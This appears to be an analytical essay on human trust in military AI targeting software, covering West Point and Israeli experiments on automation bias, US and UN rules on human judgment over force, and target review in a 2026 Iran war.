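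A simple example shows what distrust can cost. Suppose software correctly tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones 90 times out of 100, and an officer working alone manages 75. If she always accepts the software's answer, she makes 10 mistakes. If she catches all 10 of its errors but also rejects 30 of its correct answers, she makes 30. Her review improves on the software only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. (This counts all mistakes equally, which a commander deciding whether to fire would not do.)

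### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point invited 529 cadets to take part, and 236 did. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured.

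In most rounds the cadets then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

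| Result with algorithmic advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Its percentages are about twice those in the first row, mainly because it includes only rounds with wrong advice. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, don't overlap.

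The figures for rejecting correct advice are less convincing. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an algorithm, so about 524 of those rounds should have included algorithmic advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which is close to that total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the algorithm confirm it and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice. This could have happened often, since the cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but they concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

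The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI probably helped, but caution that they cannot prove it. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, so they had more reason to defer to an adviser. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public also did the task three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little since then, but this is hard to believe of university-educated people under 26.

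The Defense One headline "West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds" goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the study suggested such training could be effective and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser seems sensible, but in the experiment the description had no connection with accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct. In a real unit, the value of this habit would depend on how good the testing was.

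### Aversion among Israeli personnel

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found clearer signs of aversion in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

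The experiments compared reactions to software with reactions to people, but didn't test whether those reactions were correct. Suppose participants approved 60 percent of strikes recommended by officers and 50 percent of those recommended by software, when only 30 percent deserved approval. They would look averse to algorithms while approving far too many of the software's strikes. Extra information could also close the gap by making people accept the software's bad recommendations as well as its good ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

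The Israeli results are evidence against the assumption that soldiers will always defer to a machine, a premise of the argument that machines will come to command people. Soldiers might still defer in combat, where a reviewer may have dozens of targets waiting and a superior who wants them approved.

### When does a system deserve trust?

On the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke distinguished people's trust in a system from its trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves that trust. People can trust the wrong thing, so "trusted" is not always the praise it sounds like. He favours a view of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which makes the danger easier to see, and he wants armed forces to encourage questions about AI. He compared this to training in the laws of war, which now teaches soldiers when to question an order. A century ago, many officers might have thought such training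 impossible or harmful to discipline.

Questioning AI takes time, however, and AI is useful to armed forces largely because it saves time. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Checking every recommendation by hand would lose much of that saving. Sparrow accepts that better targeting might reduce civilian deaths, so needless distrust could waste time and lead to more deaths. Henschke also thinks some systems may deserve more trust than they get, and wants soldiers to learn when to question a machine and when to go ahead.

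Soldiers can do that only if they keep the skill to check, and Sparrow warned that they will lose it if they never train without the software. The West Point results are consistent with his warning but don't test it. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of errors because one feature of the aircraft was hidden in those rounds, so participants could not check the advice. The cadets' good record therefore applies only to cases they could judge for themselves. An officer who sees only a program's summary of thousands of intercepted calls is in a much weaker position.

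More accurate software can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has had little practice at spotting a bad one. To counter this, Lushenko proposes taking officers through the slow, manual form of planning at each rank from lieutenant to colonel, and adding AI afterwards.

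Sparrow would also limit which decisions machines make. He can imagine people one day ordering an AI to occupy a territory or win a war, but thinks this is the wrong level of decision to hand over. He argued that machines feel no regret, and that nobody can try them for war crimes or ask them to explain a death to a grieving family. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to a machine that picks a single target, so it doesn't explain why strategy in particular should stay with people. A better reason may be that strategy is harder to check. An army can test targeting software on thousands of past images, but it can't fight the same war repeatedly to test an AI general's plan.

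### Human control in US and UN rules

US policy is based on human judgment, not on the contested standard of "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A commander might exercise judgment before giving up control, by deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own target, even if nobody can call it back. An article in War on the Rocks defends this approach on the ground that talk of a human "in the loop" implies constant supervision, which even existing conventional weapons don't have. The directive also prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, as the article notes, but it does set requirements. One of those listed by the Department of Defense is that a weapon must have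 been shown to perform reliably under realistic conditions, which is a test of trustworthiness.

The directive is poorly suited to software that only recommends targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the US classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting targets, and that international forums have not agreed on a definition. If an officer approves each recommendation, a person has formally selected the target, even if they gave it little thought. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

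A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. Congress may put the current standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft defence bill for 2027. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a separate bill on the subject, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command devoted to them.

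The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without starting negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are undecided. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

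### Human review in the Iran war

The 2026 war against Iran shows why how much judgment people exercise matters as much as whether they exercise any. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

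Suppose five officers each spend eight hours a day checking targets proposed by software. With 100 targets a day, an officer can spend 24 minutes on each, enough to look at other intelligence and ask a question. With 1,000 targets, an officer has 2.4 minutes for each. A person still approves every strike, but an officer with so little time will mostly be checking that the software's file looks complete.

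Demand for targets also grows as a war goes on. A former senior military official said in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that a force works through its prepared target list after about two weeks, and commanders start demanding more. Officers who reject many recommendations would then slow the war effort, whatever they think of the software.

The final approval also doesn't cover everything the software decides. Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander, who can reject a building the software highlighted but can't consider one it left out. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short and the decision is often irreversible. If that is right,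 human control has to include earlier choices, such as how the software ranks targets and how certain it must be before it recommends one.

Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza may be an example. Early reports described operators who had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better training for operators would not have changed much, because the important decision was a rule set by their commanders.

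A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, drew attention to these problems. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's interpretation and doesn't establish that AI caused the strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

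Shereshevsky argues that targeting software could lead to far more destruction even if every strike is legal and humans have carefully reviewed and approved it. He points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have often held back simply because they couldn't find or strike every target. He contrasts a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. He presents this as theory, and says it is an open question whether armies without such software would show more restraint.

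### What can attitude surveys tell policymakers?

Surveys help predict whether troops will accept a system, and *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force's plans depend on their acceptance. If cadets are cautious about how much oversight AI needs, a rule that requires human approval will probably meet little resistance from new officers. The trust paradox gives procurement officials a reason to ask about trust separately from support.

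Surveys are much weaker evidence that human review will work. The West Point cadets and the public had almost the same trust scores but very different error rates, so scepticism in a survey doesn't show that officers will catch a machine's errors. An official might still argue that sceptical officers make further safeguards unnecessary, but to support that claim, researchers would need a test that mixes good and bad recommendations, like the one suggested for trained cadets, but at a realistic pace.

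The findings about trust don't establish whether a system is accurate enough to use, which requires technical testing, or whether a given use is legal, which is a question for lawyers. Senior officers' distrust of AI generals fits Sparrow's view about strategic command but doesn't show that he is right. Officers may know something important about the limits of machines, or they may be protecting their own profession.

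Some policy claims, though, do depend on people's attitudes. Henschke suggested that civilians would distrust an invading force if they believed AI was making its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed the laws of war and had come to help. Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint who explains that a computer told him to be there. Researchers could use a survey experiment to test how civilians would respond to such a force, but they would have to survey people who might live under occupation, not cadets.
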